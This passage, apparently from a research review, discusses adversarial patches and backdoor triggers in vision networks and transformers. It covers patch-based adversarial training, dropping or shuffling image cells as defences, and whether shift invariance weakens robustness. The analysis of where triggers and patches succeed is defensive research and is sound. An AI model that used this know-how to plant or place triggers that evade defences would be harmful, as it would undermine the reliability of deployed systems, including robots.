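On traffic signs, resistance learned at one position hardly transferred to others. The network trained on patches near the top left corner misclassified 3.0 percent of images with patches there, but 85.6 percent of images with patches at random positions. A network's learned ability to ignore a pattern can therefore be limited to one position, as can its ability to detect a trigger.

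Optimising the patch's position during training seems to help greatly on CIFAR-10, but it takes five times as many runs of the network per training patch. When Rao and colleagues allowed 50 runs for every method, training with random positions gave an error of 35.7 percent against position-optimised attacks, and training with optimised positions gave 56.5 percent. Extra steps spent improving the pixels helped more than searching for a bad position. On traffic signs, the best result with 50 runs came from a search that used fewer runs per step by trying only one random direction at a time. Its error was 10.4 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for random positions.

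This training did not reduce accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the error on these images was 9.7 percent after training without patches and 8.8 percent after training with optimised ones. On traffic signs, it was 2.7 percent in both cases. However, the method does not guarantee protection against stronger attacks. It also gives no direct protection against an unknown backdoor trigger, because the training patches need not resemble it. Neural Cleanse removes a backdoor by similar training with the trigger itself, so it first has to find that trigger.

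Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply a related method to robots. They train the part of the model that processes camera images to represent a patched image the same way as the clean one. During training, they regularly restart the patch from random pixels to vary it. They report that this also made the model more resistant to patches from earlier attacks.

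### Dropping or shuffling a transformer's cells

A transformer can leave out some cells of an image or process them in a different order. Earlier results allow a rough estimate of how either change would affect patch attacks and backdoor triggers.

If a defender drops half of the 196 cells at random, a pattern that fills exactly one cell remains half the time. A pattern spread over four cells remains complete only about 6 percent of the time, though part of it may still be enough to work. Dropping fewer cells preserves more of the object but also more of the patterns, and with 32 cells dropped, a one-cell pattern would remain 84 percent of the time. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary corruptions of 32 cells rarely fooled DeiT-small, which suggests that dropping that many would reduce clean accuracy only slightly. A defender could also drop different cells in repeated runs and look for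 labels that change, which comes close to masking every position.

Shuffling moves a pattern to a random cell, so a one-cell trigger should then succeed about as often as it does on average across all positions. In *PASTA*, that average was low for BadNets triggers but nearly 100 percent for a trigger that replaced the central cell in training. Shuffling should therefore disable BadNets triggers but barely affect the central-cell trigger. It should also work best against adversarial patches made for one position.

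Shuffling also breaks up the object, so it probably lowers clean accuracy more than dropping a few cells does. In a transformer without position vectors, however, shuffling would affect neither accuracy nor the attack.

### Does shift invariance make a network easier to attack?

If position sensitivity limits where a trigger or patch works, making a network more shift-invariant might help the attacker. The most direct research on this concerns a different attack, in which tiny changes across the whole image alter the predicted label. A patch changes only the pixels it covers, but can change them by any amount.

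Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, start with two images of d pixels. Both are grey, with value 0, except that one has a white pixel of value 1 and the other a black pixel of value −1 in the same place. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign. If position matters, it can put all its weight on the dot, and a change must then have length 1 to reach the boundary between the classes. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.)

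If the classifier has to give the same answer for all cyclic shifts, it can use only the sum of the pixels. Subtracting 1/d from every pixel brings the sum for the white dot to zero, and the length of this change is

√(d · (1/d)²) = 1/√d

For an image 224 pixels wide, this is 1/224, so the invariant classifier is 224 times easier to disturb. Singla and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one convolutional layer and global average pooling have the same boundary in this example.

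In the same example, a patch placed away from the dot has no effect on the classifier that puts all its weight on the dot. Two black pixels anywhere else in the image reverse the invariant classifier's label, because they outweigh the white one. Invariance lets a small pattern work in every position here, but two dots on a grey background are far from a realistic task.

Singla and colleagues also tested trained networks. In one experiment, they varied only the amount of circular padding in a network for handwritten digits. Its consistency under shifts was 18 percent with no padding and 98 percent with the most padding, and the more consistent networks were less robust to small changes. On ImageNet, AlexNet and two vision transformers were less consistent but more robust than the ResNets they were compared with. The ImageNet comparisons are weaker evidence because the architectures differ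 in many other ways.

Shift invariance reduced robustness on one artificial dataset but not on another. When the data were random vectors, with 50 per class, the average length of the change needed to alter the label was 0.113 for a dense network and 0.033 for an invariant convolutional one. When the data were waves of different frequencies, the convolutional network was more robust, at 0.272 against 0.129. Shifting a wave produces only combinations of the same two waves, whereas shifting a random vector produces many new directions that the classifier must treat alike. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when it brings the classes closer together.

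Removing aliasing seems to have benefits that can outweigh any harm from greater shift invariance. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, found that reducing aliasing made classifiers more robust to small adversarial changes. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that its pooling method improved both consistency under shifts and robustness. In an adversarially trained ResNet on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under one attack from 77.6 to 81.4 percent, and clean accuracy from 82.9 to 84.8 percent.

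The effect of symmetry on robustness also depends on the type of symmetry and the attack. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) argues that layers equivariant to rotation and scale improve robustness to small changes. Shift invariance helps by definition when the attack is itself a shift. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) found that keeping position vectors in an alias-free transformer at test time can make it more vulnerable to shifts chosen by an attacker.

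None of these studies tested adversarial patches or backdoor triggers, and their results for small changes may not apply to either. In the comparison by Singla and colleagues, the vision transformers resisted small changes better than the ResNets did, but the patches of Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50.

For localised patterns, invariance could also separately affect how well an attack works at its best position and how many positions it works at. An attacker who can place a pattern on exact pixels needs only one position that works well, while one using a printed sticker needs the attack to work at many. Researchers could measure both effects by adapting the padding experiment of Singla and colleagues. They would train the same series of networks with a trigger at one position, make patches for clean copies of the networks, and map how well the triggers and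 patches work at every position. If greater invariance only widened the area where an attack works, the added risk would come mainly from physical attacks.
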